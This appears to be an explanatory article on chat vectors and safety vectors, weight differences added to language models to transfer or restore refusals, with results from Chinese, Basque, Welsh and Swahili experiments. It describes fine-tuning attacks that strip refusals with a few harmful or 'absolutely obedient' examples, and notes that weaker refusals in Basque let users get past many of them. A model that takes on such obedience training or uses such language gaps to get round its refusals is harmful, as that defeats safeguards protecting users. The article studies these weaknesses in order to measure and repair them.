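# Chat vectors and safety vectors: restoring or transferring alignment by adding weight differences

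## Base models, aligned models and the difference between their weights

A chat vector is the weights of an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, minus the weights of the base model from which it was trained. Researchers add this difference to other models with the same architecture, most often models trained further in a new language, to give them chat behaviour and refusals without repeating the alignment training. A safety vector is a related difference meant to carry only refusal, and researchers mainly use it to restore refusals that later training has weakened. Adding either vector to a model is a form of model merging, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines as combining the parameters of several networks into a single model without additional training.

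A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Developers set them in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style, since both are plausible continuations.

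A base model becomes an aligned model through further training on much less data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations of good answers, then optimisation against human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the second model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists RLHF and DPO as typical methods that providers use before release to make their models refuse harmful requests. Companies usually publish the aligned model under a name ending in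 "Chat" or "Instruct".

These stages normally don't change the architecture. The aligned model has the same layers as its base model, with matrices of the same shapes, so each weight in one corresponds to the weight at the same position in the other. A short script can therefore subtract one model's weights from the other's.

### Task arithmetic

Computing with such differences goes back to work that Ilharco and colleagues published in December 2022. A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights it started from. Adding it to a model should improve performance on the task, and adding several at once can improve several tasks. Subtracting it, called negation, should make the model worse at the task. A scaling coefficient multiplies the vector before addition or subtraction to set the size of the change. Ilharco and colleagues also tried analogies of the form "A is to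 B as C is to D", in which vectors from three of the tasks could improve performance on the fourth with no data from it. A chat vector fits that pattern, since the base model is to the aligned model as a base model trained on, say, more Korean text is to a Korean chat model that nobody has trained yet.

The safety work grew out of their experiment on toxic text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, on toxic comments, took the task vector, and subtracted it from the original model. The share of generated texts that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model remained almost as good at predicting Wikipedia text as before. GPT-2 had no refusal behavior, so the experiment measured only its tendency to generate toxic text and did not show what would happen in a chat model. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), subtraction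 alone failed to reduce toxicity effectively in Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to a component that the toxic vector shares with vectors for unrelated tasks. The researchers used seven other fine-tuned models to identify the shared component and removed it. Subtracting the remaining vector then lowered toxicity while maintaining accuracy on the control tasks.

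The calculation itself fits on one line if a model has only two weights. Let the base model be (1.0, 2.0) and the aligned model (1.2, 1.7). The difference is (0.2, −0.3), and this is the chat vector. Now suppose that someone takes the base model and continues its pretraining on text in another language, which moves the weights to (1.5, 2.1). Adding the chat vector gives

(1.5, 2.1) + (0.2, −0.3) = (1.7, 1.8).

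The new model contains both changes, the (0.5, 0.1) from the language training and the (0.2, −0.3) from alignment. A scaling coefficient of 0.5 would halve the alignment change and give (1.6, 1.95). The procedure is the same for a real model with billions of weights, and it needs no training data. But the arithmetic produces a set of weights whichever models are used, and most sets of weights are useless as language models.

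### Why the models must share an ancestor

The two models must share an architecture, since matrices of different shapes cannot be added, but this is not enough because the order of hidden units within each layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with the corresponding rows and columns of the weight matrices on either side, does not change what the network computes. A network with L hidden layers of n units each therefore has (n!)^L equivalent arrangements, as Song and Zheng explain. Two networks that started from different random weights will have settled into unrelated arrangements. Position 40 in some layer might respond to dates in one network and to French verbs in the other, so a difference computed from the first would alter the wrong thing in the second. Fine-tuning from a common pretrained model avoids this, because pretraining has already given each unit a role and later training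 tends to preserve it.

Fine-tuning from the same pretrained model also keeps the models' weights close together. Such models tend to lie in the same basin of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, which means that the loss stays low along a straight line between their weights. Song and Zheng show that the loss of the average of two such models exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between them, where L here measures how sharply the loss can curve.

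Adding a chat vector at full strength goes further than averaging, though. In the two-weight example, the average of the aligned model and the further-trained model is (1.35, 1.9). The sum, (1.7, 1.8), lies in the same direction from the base model but twice as far away. The bound does not cover the sum, so it suggests why the method might work but does not guarantee that it will. It also suggests that problems are to be expected when long further training has moved a model's weights far from those of the base model.

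Staying in a region of low loss does not guarantee that a model keeps both sets of skills. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) argue in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* that the decisive property is weight disentanglement, meaning that separate directions in weight space control the model's behaviour on separate kinds of input, so a step along one direction leaves the other behaviours unchanged. They studied vision-language models. Refusal in a chat model seems a harder case, because it applies to every topic on which a user might ask for something harmful.

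### LoRA, singular vectors and projection

Many later methods use a little linear algebra to split a weight difference into parts before adding it or removing some of it.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that saves memory and computation. The trainer keeps an original weight matrix W fixed, learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W, giving W + BA. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold 131,072 together, less than 1% of that. Here 16 is the rank of the update, the maximum number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix. Since BA has the same shape as W, one can add, subtract or scale it like any other weight difference.

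Singular vectors come from a standard way of writing any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size. The directions are the singular vectors and the sizes are the singular values. Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along its input direction, multiplies that amount by its size, and outputs the result along its output direction. When a few pieces of a weight change are much larger than the others, keeping only those gives a compact approximation of the whole change.

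Projection keeps only the part of a change that lies in a chosen set of directions. In the two-weight example, language training changed the weights by (0.5, 0.1). Projecting this change onto the direction of the chat vector, (0.2, −0.3), gives about (0.11, −0.16). The remainder, about (0.39, 0.26), is at right angles to the chat vector. In a full-size model, the chosen directions might be the leading singular vectors of a weight difference, and one can keep either the projected part of an update or the remainder. Because the split is purely geometric, it doesn't guarantee that the part along "alignment" directions affects refusals and nothing else.

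### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

People want safety vectors because further training tends to make aligned models less safe, sometimes drastically, even if the person doing the training does not intend it.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the standard demonstration of this finding in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two aligned models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and tested them with 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. Training Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers raised its rate from 0.3% to 80.0%. Training it on only ten examples, in five gradient steps (small adjustments of the weights), raised the rate to 50.0%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten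 examples raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

Filtering the training data for harmful content would not have prevented all of this. In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations with nothing toxic in them, which trained the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and to begin its answers by cheerfully agreeing. After five passes over the data, the harmfulness rate for Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from 0% to 72.1%. They then trained the model on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, with Meta's recommended settings and a single pass over the data. The rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. On Dolly, a similar dataset, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1%, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. These increases are much smaller than those from the deliberate attacks, but well-meaning developers would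 cause them without noticing. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made them larger.

Work from 2026 shows that the problem persists in models newer than those of 2023. Guo and colleagues report that after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the share of harmful answers from aligned models rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics problems made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B substantially less safe, though less so than harmful data did.

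Researchers don't yet know why the outcomes differ so much. One line of work, which *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews, attributes the damage to particular benign examples that resemble harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested a version of this by choosing training examples whose gradients (the directions in which they push the weights) conflicted most with safety, examples that conflicted least, and examples at random. All three sets damaged refusals to a comparable degree. Training settings may also explain some of the variation, given what Qi and colleagues saw with learning rates and batch sizes. Together, these results suggest that benign fine-tuning often weakens refusals and can destroy them, and that the only way to know how much it does so in a given case is to measure.

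The damage looks reversible, which is important for the idea of repairing it with a weight difference. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples restored refusals, and that starting each answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. The phrase contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so it seems that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests but no longer connects them to refusal.

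### Measuring refusal, and what recovers

The unsafe rate is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully. Papers also call it the unsafety score, harmfulness rate or attack success rate, and they differ on what counts as a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues counted only answers that got the top score on a five-point harmfulness scale, while Guo and colleagues counted any answer that a judging model labelled unsafe.

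A model that refuses everything has a low unsafe rate, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal. This is the refusal of harmless requests, typically ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. For this reason, *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses both 420 harmful prompts and 350 benign ones in its tests.

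To compare repairs across models that lost different amounts of safety, it helps to compute the share of safety recovered:

(unsafe rate after fine-tuning − unsafe rate after repair) ÷ (unsafe rate after fine-tuning − unsafe rate of the original aligned model).

Figures from Qi and colleagues illustrate the measure, although they applied their remedy during fine-tuning, not afterwards. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca. When they mixed 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, the rate was 22.1%, so the share of the increase prevented was (31.8 − 22.1) ÷ (31.8 − 5.5), or about 37%. With 500 safety examples, the rate was 19.7% and the share 46%, so more safety data did not make the model safer here. When fine-tuning has done little damage, the denominator is small and a few prompts can change the result substantially. The share can also exceed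 100% if the repaired model refuses more than the original did, which may indicate over-refusal more than success.

All of these numbers depend on who or what reads the answers. The cheapest method searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the answer as harmful if it finds none. The alternative is to have another language model read the request and the answer together and give a verdict. Qi and colleagues applied both to the same outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo:

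| Fine-tuning data | Harmful by keyword search | Harmful by GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (system prompt of the harmful runs) | 4.55% | 1.8% |
| 10 harmful examples | 76.97% | 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 90.91% | 91.8% |
| None (system prompt of the Alpaca runs) | 11.21% | 5.5% |
| Alpaca, one pass | 44.55% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca, five passes | 37.27% | 23.0% |

Keyword search found less harm than the GPT-4 judge after harmful fine-tuning and more after benign fine-tuning, so no fixed correction would reconcile the two columns. Individual answers help explain why they differ. When asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, one fine-tuned model wrote an article concluding that no such link exists. The keyword search marked it as harmful because it contained no apology, while GPT-4 gave it the best possible score. When asked how to smuggle illegal substances past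 airport security, a model gave instructions. GPT-4 scored the answer 5, but the keyword search counted it as a refusal because it contained "illegal", a word on the keyword list. The columns also use different thresholds, since a vague or half-compliant answer may contain no stock phrase and still score below 5.

The bias matters especially for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes the wording of refusals as well as their number. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* reports only judged refusal rates, on the grounds that pattern matching undercounts refusals in such models by an amount that varies with their style. A keyword count could therefore exaggerate both the damage done by fine-tuning and the benefit of a repair that restores the original model's phrasing.

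Judging models are better but have their own limits. Qi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human raters on 400 answers, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.792 when answers were classed only as harmful or harmless, and 0.539 on the full five-point scale. Judges agree less well with one another. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven safety judges reached a Fleiss' kappa, the equivalent for more than two raters, of only 0.232 over the full set of answers. A difference of a few points between two papers is therefore hard to interpret when they use different judges.

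Changing the language also makes responses harder to judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges gave inconsistent verdicts on translated or paraphrased versions of the same response. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that human and model evaluators agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 97% of tasks but disagreed about refusal in 8% of tasks in some sets. In one French test, the model's response contained both a secret password and a statement that it could not reveal the password, and the judge accepted the statement.

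## Adding a chat vector to a model trained further in a new language

Continual pretraining on text in a new language can make a mostly English base model fluent in that language, but the result is still a base model. The usual next step is to align it with demonstrations and human preferences in the new language, which are scarce for most languages. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023; published at ACL 2024) replaced this step by adding the chat vector to the model's weights. The paper introduced the term "chat vector" and remains the main source of evidence on whether refusals carry over to another language.

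### Four training orders

Huang and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, Meta's base model, on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from news, educational material, Wikipedia, government reports, academic abstracts and a dictionary. They then subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of Llama-2-chat, its aligned version, and added the full difference (a scaling coefficient of 1) to the Chinese-trained model. They did not train the model any further after this step.

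To find out how this compares with ordinary training, they built four models from the same ingredients:

- Fine-tuning alone: continual pretraining of Llama 2 on Chinese text, then fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese prompts with answers written by GPT-4.
- Vector alone: continual pretraining of Llama 2, then addition of the chat vector.
- Fine-tuning plus vector: continual pretraining of Llama 2, fine-tuning on the Chinese prompts, then addition of the chat vector.
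- Aligned start: continual pretraining and fine-tuning of Llama-2-chat itself, with no addition at any point.

They measured helpfulness with the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 varied questions that GPT-4 translated into Chinese. GPT-4 also scored the responses out of 10, with its own answers set as worth full marks. For safety, they drew 200 prompts from each of seven categories of the Chinese benchmark Safety Prompts and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each response was safe. The last column below is the simple average of the seven unsafe rates.

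| Model | Helpfulness score | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, crime | Unsafe, seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% | 21.4% |
| Vector alone | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| Fine-tuning plus vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Aligned start | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 7.9% |

The vector alone gave a more helpful model than fine-tuning alone, and the combination was best. Adding a system prompt lowered all four scores but did not change their ranking. The vector alone did worse than fine-tuning alone on a second set of models. Huang and colleagues repeated three of the orders with Chinese-LLaMA, a public 13-billion-weight model that another team had trained further in Chinese, and with that team's own fine-tuned version of it. Fine-tuning alone scored 7.58, the vector alone scored 7.07, and the combination was again best at 7.86. Whether the vector beats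 fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on how good the fine-tuning is.

The safety figures in the table show a larger effect. A model trained on 80,000 helpful answers, without any training in refusal, tends to answer whatever it is asked, and fine-tuning alone produced unsafe responses to 66% of the insult prompts. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model lowered this to 7.5%. The gap is widest for insults, and results in other categories are less uniform. On prompts about physical harm, the vector-only model was unsafe 5.5% of the time (11 answers), compared with 1.5% (3 answers) for the model with fine-tuning alone. Huang and colleagues give no unsafe rate for Llama-2-chat on these prompts, so readers cannot calculate the share of safety recovered.

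The aligned start, which many developers would try first, was about as safe as the vector alone and clearly less safe than fine-tuning plus the vector, although it begins with a model that already refuses. On prompts about crime, its unsafe rate was 14.5%, compared with 2.5% for fine-tuning plus the vector. Training an aligned model on billions of tokens of ordinary text apparently removes some of its alignment, much as benign fine-tuning does. A vector added at the end isn't exposed to that training. The aligned-start model also did worse in one dialogue in the paper, in which a user asked the model to remember a phrase and later asked for it back. It failed, while the model with fine-tuning plus the vector succeeded, even though the fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges.

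The models refused much less reliably when the harmful request came inside a role-play. On 1,000 such prompts, the unsafe rate was 46.6% for fine-tuning alone, 32.1% for fine-tuning plus the vector, and 23.0% for the vector alone. Fine-tuning made the model with the vector safer on plain requests but less safe on role-play prompts, and the paper does not explain why.

### Knowledge, English and other models

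Huang and colleagues used TMMLU+, a set of multiple-choice questions in Traditional Chinese on 66 subjects, to check whether adding the vector damaged what the model had learned from the Chinese text. For this test they used separate models with 7 billion weights, which they had trained on different data. The scores were 25.91% after continual pretraining, 26.93% with the vector added and 27.30% with fine-tuning instead of the vector. They conclude that the knowledge survived. But the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the test can hardly detect a loss when every model scores near chance.

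On the English version of the 80 questions, the Chinese model with the vector scored far higher than the one with Chinese fine-tuning (7.04 against 1.64), though lower than the 7-billion-weight Llama-2-chat (7.91). On the Chinese version, the model with the vector scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned one (6.58 against 6.33), and Llama-2-chat scored 5.23.

The method also worked with other chat vectors, another language and a different base model. Two chat vectors that Huang and colleagues computed from other teams' aligned versions of Llama 2 gave scores of 7.28 and 6.85 in Chinese, close to the 7.03 from Meta's. A Korean version of Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the vector, compared with 4.15 for a fine-tuned Korean model. They also tested Breeze, which a Taiwanese company had built by training Mistral-7B further in Traditional Chinese. Breeze scored 7.77 with half the Mistral chat vector,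 compared with 7.34 for the company's own instruction-tuned version. Breeze has a larger vocabulary than Mistral, so the matrices that handle individual tokens don't match, and Huang and colleagues left them out of the addition. Later methods for expanded vocabularies, such as ElChat, deal with this problem more fully. In all of these runs, Huang and colleagues measured only helpfulness, and they did not test whether Korean or Mistral-based models also acquire refusals this way.

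### Answers in the wrong language

Meta aligned Llama-2-chat mainly on English conversations. The chat vector contains everything that this training changed, which seems to include a tendency to answer in English. When asked in Chinese how to obtain drugs, the vector-only model refused properly, but in English.

Huang and colleagues counted how often this happened with a language detector. The table combines their counts with the unsafe rates for insults.

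| Model | Vicuna answers in Chinese | Safety answers in Chinese | Unsafe, insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Their own Chinese Llama 2* | | | |
| Fine-tuning alone | 98.8% | 99.9% | 66.0% |
| Vector alone | 92.5% | 62.6% | 13.5% |
| Fine-tuning plus vector | 98.8% | 100% | 7.5% |
| *Chinese-LLaMA* | | | |
| Fine-tuning alone | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Vector alone | 65.0% | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Half vector alone | 100% | 99.9% | 47.5% |
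| Fine-tuning plus vector | 66.3% | 48.1% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning plus half vector | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |

Chinese-LLaMA with the full vector and no fine-tuning had an unsafe rate of only 2.5% on insults, but it answered just 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese. The judge was right to call refusals in English safe, but they don't establish that the model would refuse when writing Chinese. The seven unsafe rates for this model correspond to a total of 10 unsafe answers in 1,400. If the language count covers the same prompts, about 293 of the answers were in Chinese, and even if all 10 unsafe ones were among them, the unsafe rate in Chinese would be only 3.4%. But the prompts answered in Chinese may have been milder. If the model switches to English whenever it refuses, the Chinese answers reveal little about how it would handle a dangerous request in a conversation that stayed in Chinese.

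The results give some reason to suspect such a switch. Three of the four models with the full vector answered in Chinese less often on the safety prompts than on the ordinary Vicuna questions, and for Chinese-LLaMA without fine-tuning the share fell from 65.0% to 20.9%. The exception was Huang and colleagues' own fine-tuned model, which answered almost everything in Chinese on both sets. The models may tend to refuse in English because the refusals in the vector come from English training. But the two sets of prompts differ in other ways too, and the paper does not sort the answers by both language and safety, which would show whether the switch occurs.

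With the chat vector halved (a scaling coefficient of 0.5), Chinese-LLaMA without fine-tuning answered 99.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese, but its unsafe rate rose to 47.5% on insults and from zero to 28.5% on discrimination. Its helpfulness score also fell, from 7.07 to 4.61. Halving changed the language of the answers and also weakened everything in the vector, including the ability to follow instructions, so these results don't show that the full vector provided refusals only in English.

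After fine-tuning, adding half the vector was enough. The model answered all the safety prompts in Chinese, was unsafe on 1.5% of insults and scored 7.89 for helpfulness. The vector accounts for only part of the low unsafe rate, since the fine-tuned model was already at 5.0% without it. On 200 prompts, adding the vector reduced the number of unsafe answers from 10 to 3.

The best evidence that a chat vector can make a model refuse in Chinese comes from the other family of models. Huang and colleagues' own fine-tuned model gave 99.9% of its answers to the safety prompts in Chinese without the vector and 100% with it, while the unsafe rate on insults fell from 66.0% to 7.5%. The language of the answers barely changed, so it cannot explain the improvement. It is unclear why the full vector left this model answering in Chinese but made fine-tuned Chinese-LLaMA answer in English more than half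 the time. Different teams had trained the two models on different data.

### Refusals in Basque, Welsh and Swahili

Traditional Chinese is a relatively easy case because there is so much text in it. Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025), in *DIPLomA*, applied the same addition to Basque, using Llama-3.1-8B, and had people rate the results. Their main change is English replay, which mixes some English text into the continual pretraining to help the model retain its English. The training text was about 80% Basque (531 million words) and 20% English, and the pretraining took 512 GPU hours. They then added the full weight difference between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its base model.

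For comparison, they trained two models in the conventional way, using 261,000 instruction-and-answer pairs they had translated into Basque, again with some English mixed in. One started from the aligned Llama and the other from the Basque base model. Native speakers judged the Basque answers to 100 ordinary instructions and 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and a professional translator judged the quality of the language. GPT-4o judged the English answers. The figures are the percentages of answers that passed.

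| Model | Basque: correct | Basque: good language | Basque: safe | English: correct | English: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15 | 37 | 7 | 81 | 94 |
| The same, fine-tuned on Basque instructions | 45 | 58 | 23 | 77 | 90 |
| Basque base model, fine-tuned on Basque instructions | 42 | 76 | 5 | 63 | 15 |
| Basque base model plus chat vector | 69 | 79 | 55 | 76 | 94 |

These figures agree well with the Chinese ones. Instruction data again taught a base model to be helpful but not to refuse, since the fine-tuned Basque base model gave safe answers to only 5% of harmful requests in Basque and 15% in English. The chat vector gave the model both helpfulness and refusal, but refusal transferred incompletely. With the vector, the model gave safe answers to 94% of the harmful requests in English and 55% of the same requests in Basque, so a user could get past many refusals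 by asking in Basque.

Raters could mark a Basque answer as too incoherent to judge, so subtracting the safety score from 100 does not give the unsafe rate. A model that barely speaks Basque will produce some incoherent answers. The aligned Llama scored 7%, and the other 93% may be a mixture of harmful answers and nonsense. Part of the rise to 55% may therefore come from the model becoming able to write a proper refusal. The rating instructions also assume that the answer is in Basque and do not ask the rater to check, so a refusal in English could have counted as safe. The language scores suggest that English answers were not common on ordinary instructions, where 79% of the answers were good Basque, but the Chinese results show that a model's answers to ordinary and harmful requests can differ in language.

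Sarasua and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the Basque answers. It agreed with the human raters on about 90% of safety verdicts but was more lenient with every model. For the model with the vector, it rated 62% of answers safe, compared with the humans' 55%. GPT-4o was the only judge for Welsh and Swahili, where the researchers used machine-translated prompts. By its verdicts, the share of safe answers rose from 21% to 86% in Welsh and from 26% to 79% in Swahili, with 95% of English answers safe in both cases. Leniency of this size can't explain such large gains, but the exact levels are less certain than those for Basque.

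Smaller Llama models gained less. The share of answers in Basque that GPT-4o rated safe rose from 1% to 21% for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and from 4% to 44% for one with 3 billion. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, rose from 20% to 85%, well above the 62% that the much larger Llama reached.

To find out what the English replay contributed, the researchers trained another Basque model with no English text and added the same vector. In Basque, this model followed instructions about as well as the one trained with replay, with 70% correct against 72%. In English, it got only 10% correct against 76%, and 72% of its answers were safe against 94%, so replay mainly protects English. In Basque, the model without replay was safer, at 72% against 62%. Sarasua and colleagues suggest a trade-off between specialising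 in Basque and keeping other languages, but with 100 prompts and one training run of each kind, this difference could also be partly chance.

### Moving the language into the aligned model

One can also look at the same addition from the other side. Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, describe their aim as teaching a new language to a model that already follows instructions. They subtract the original base model from the language-trained one and add that difference to the aligned model. When both differences go in at full strength, the order makes no difference:

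language-trained + (aligned − base) = aligned + (language-trained − base).

In the earlier example with two weights, adding the language change (0.5, 0.1) to the aligned model (1.2, 1.7) gives (1.7, 1.8), the same result as adding the chat vector to the language-trained model. So a group with little computing power can train a base model on its language once, save the weight difference, and add it to each stronger aligned version that the developer later builds from the same base.

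Valero and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 and trained base models for Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish on roughly 3.5 billion tokens each, plus a little English. The simplest merging method they compared was a weighted average of the aligned model and the language-trained one. An equal average applies only half of each model's changes to the base weights, while task arithmetic adds them in full. They also tried two methods that delete part of a weight difference before adding it. DARE deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90%, for example, it multiplies the rest by ten. Breadcrumbs deletes the smallest and largest changes in each layer.

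Knowledge of the language transferred well. With averaging, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on Basque multiple-choice tests rose from 49.3% to 58.4%. Its BLEU score for translation into Basque, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 7.2 to 12.3. Gains in Spanish, which Llama already knew, were small. Instruction-following transferred less well. The table gives results on IFEval, a test of requirements that a program can check, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas.

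| Model | Basque | Galician | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 40.2 | 58.7 | 52.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, averaged | 40.0 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full addition | 50.7 | 35.0 | 42.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, aligned | 54.1 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, averaged | 43.4 | 63.1 | 59.5 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, full addition | 55.9 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 81.0 |

Averaging lowered Qwen3 8B's scores by 11 to 15 points in every language, while full addition slightly improved its ability. For Llama 3.1, full addition helped in Basque but seriously harmed performance in Galician. Breadcrumbs sometimes failed badly, leaving Llama 3.1 with translation scores near zero in Galician and Catalan. The researchers found no method that was best for every model and language, and they recommend testing each combination.

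Valero and colleagues measured knowledge, translation and instruction-following, but they didn't test refusal or give the models any harmful requests. They also removed the IFEval items that ask for an answer in a particular language, about 5% of the test, because the versions of the test differed on them. Those items were the most likely to have revealed the problem that Huang and colleagues ran into. Full addition can leave instruction-following intact in one language and cut it by 24 points in another, so refusals may not transfer evenly across languages either.

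### Choosing the scaling coefficient

Huang and colleagues tried only two strengths, 0.5 and 1. Sarasua and colleagues tried nine values from 0 to 1 with their Basque model. The model followed instructions best at 1 but predicted Basque text best at 0.6. The translator judged 88% of its answers to be good Basque at 0.6, compared with 79% at 1. A strong chat vector evidently interferes somewhat with the new language even when the model keeps answering in it.

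Valero and colleagues varied the strength of the language difference instead. Increasing it tended to weaken instruction-following, and with task arithmetic the model collapsed at around 1.5 times full strength. They found values between 0.5 and 1 safest. *BYOL* (2026) merged versions of Google's Gemma 3 specialised in Chichewa and Māori with the general aligned model, using two weights that add up to 1. As the specialised model's weight increased, accuracy in the new language rose and English accuracy fell. The average of the two was highest when that weight was 0.6.

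In *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues see this trade-off as a basic weakness of merging a language-trained model with its aligned counterpart, since protecting the original abilities dilutes the new language and protecting the new language dilutes the original abilities. To avoid it, they propose adding an enlarged version of the chat vector to a mixture-of-experts model, in which separate groups of weights serve different languages. In their tests, this improved performance in the new languages while preserving the original abilities better than baselines with similar size or compute.

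The choice of 0.6 for Basque did not take refusals into account. Sarasua and colleagues measured instruction-following and fluency at all nine values but reported safety only at full strength. The only direct test of a reduced vector on harmful requests is the half-strength experiment with Chinese-LLaMA. Unsafe answers to insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5% without fine-tuning and did not rise with fine-tuning. A developer who lowers the coefficient to get more natural text could therefore lose refusals without noticing, and should measure the unsafe rate at each strength.

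### Keeping the chat template during pretraining

A different approach is to train the aligned model directly while protecting its chat behaviour. *InstructionCP* (Chen and Lee, 2024), by two of the researchers who had worked on the chat vector, proposed doing this with the chat template, the markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Ordinary continual pretraining uses plain text without these markers. The paper's method, InsCP, leaves the user's message empty and puts each piece of training text where the model's answer would go. The model still learns to predict the next token, but in a format that resembles its alignment training, which the researchers hoped would stop it from forgetting how to chat.

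The InsCP experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on only 0.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. The original model answered Chinese prompts in Chinese 9% of the time, compared with 49% after plain continual pretraining on the same data and 99% after InsCP. The InsCP model also still answered English prompts in English 99% of the time. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns, InsCP raised the Chinese score from 4.1 to 6.7 out of 10, while the English score fell only from 7.8 to 7.6. Plain continual pretraining cut the English score to 4.3, and the resulting model's responses drifted off topic and failed to stop when they should.

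GPT-4 scored these Chinese conversations and was instructed to give zero to any answer in another language. Huang and colleagues asked their judge only to consider the use of Chinese along with other qualities, and Chinese-LLaMA with the full vector scored 7.07 even though it answered about a third of the questions in another language. It would presumably have scored much lower under the stricter rule, so the two papers' helpfulness scores aren't comparable. Chen and Lee did not test a chat vector alongside InsCP, so these experiments don't directly compare the two methods.

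InsCP needs only the aligned model, which is an advantage when a developer has not released the base model. The chat vector needs both models, but it works with ordinary text. InsCP worked best with answers from instruction datasets that the model could already predict well, and Chen and Lee acknowledge that these can be hard to find in quantity for some languages.

Chen and Lee report that InsCP preserves the effects of RLHF, but their evidence on safety is indirect. They used ToxiGen, which measures toxic language about social groups, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The toxicity score in Chinese was 0.14 for the original model, 0.26 after plain continual pretraining and 0.16 after InsCP, so InsCP was clearly better than plain training. But a model can give instructions for making a weapon in non-toxic language, so a low toxicity score does not mean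 that it refuses harmful requests.

### Which experiments measured refusal

The same limitation applies to *BYOL*. Its merged models had bias and toxicity scores close to those of Gemma 3, but the tests were in English and did not measure refusal. Only two of the works gave a model harmful requests in its new language and judged whether it complied.

| Work | Abilities tested | Measure of harm | Refusal in the new language |
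|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Helpfulness, knowledge | Unsafe rate, toxicity | Chinese only, judged by GPT-3.5 |
| Sarasua and colleagues | Instruction-following, fluency | Share of safe answers | Basque, judged by native speakers; Welsh and Swahili, judged by GPT-4o |
| Valero and colleagues | Knowledge, translation, instruction-following | None | Not measured |
| *BYOL* | Accuracy in English and the new language | Bias and toxicity, in English | Not measured |
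| Chen and Lee | Language of answers, knowledge, conversation | Toxicity, truthfulness | Not measured |

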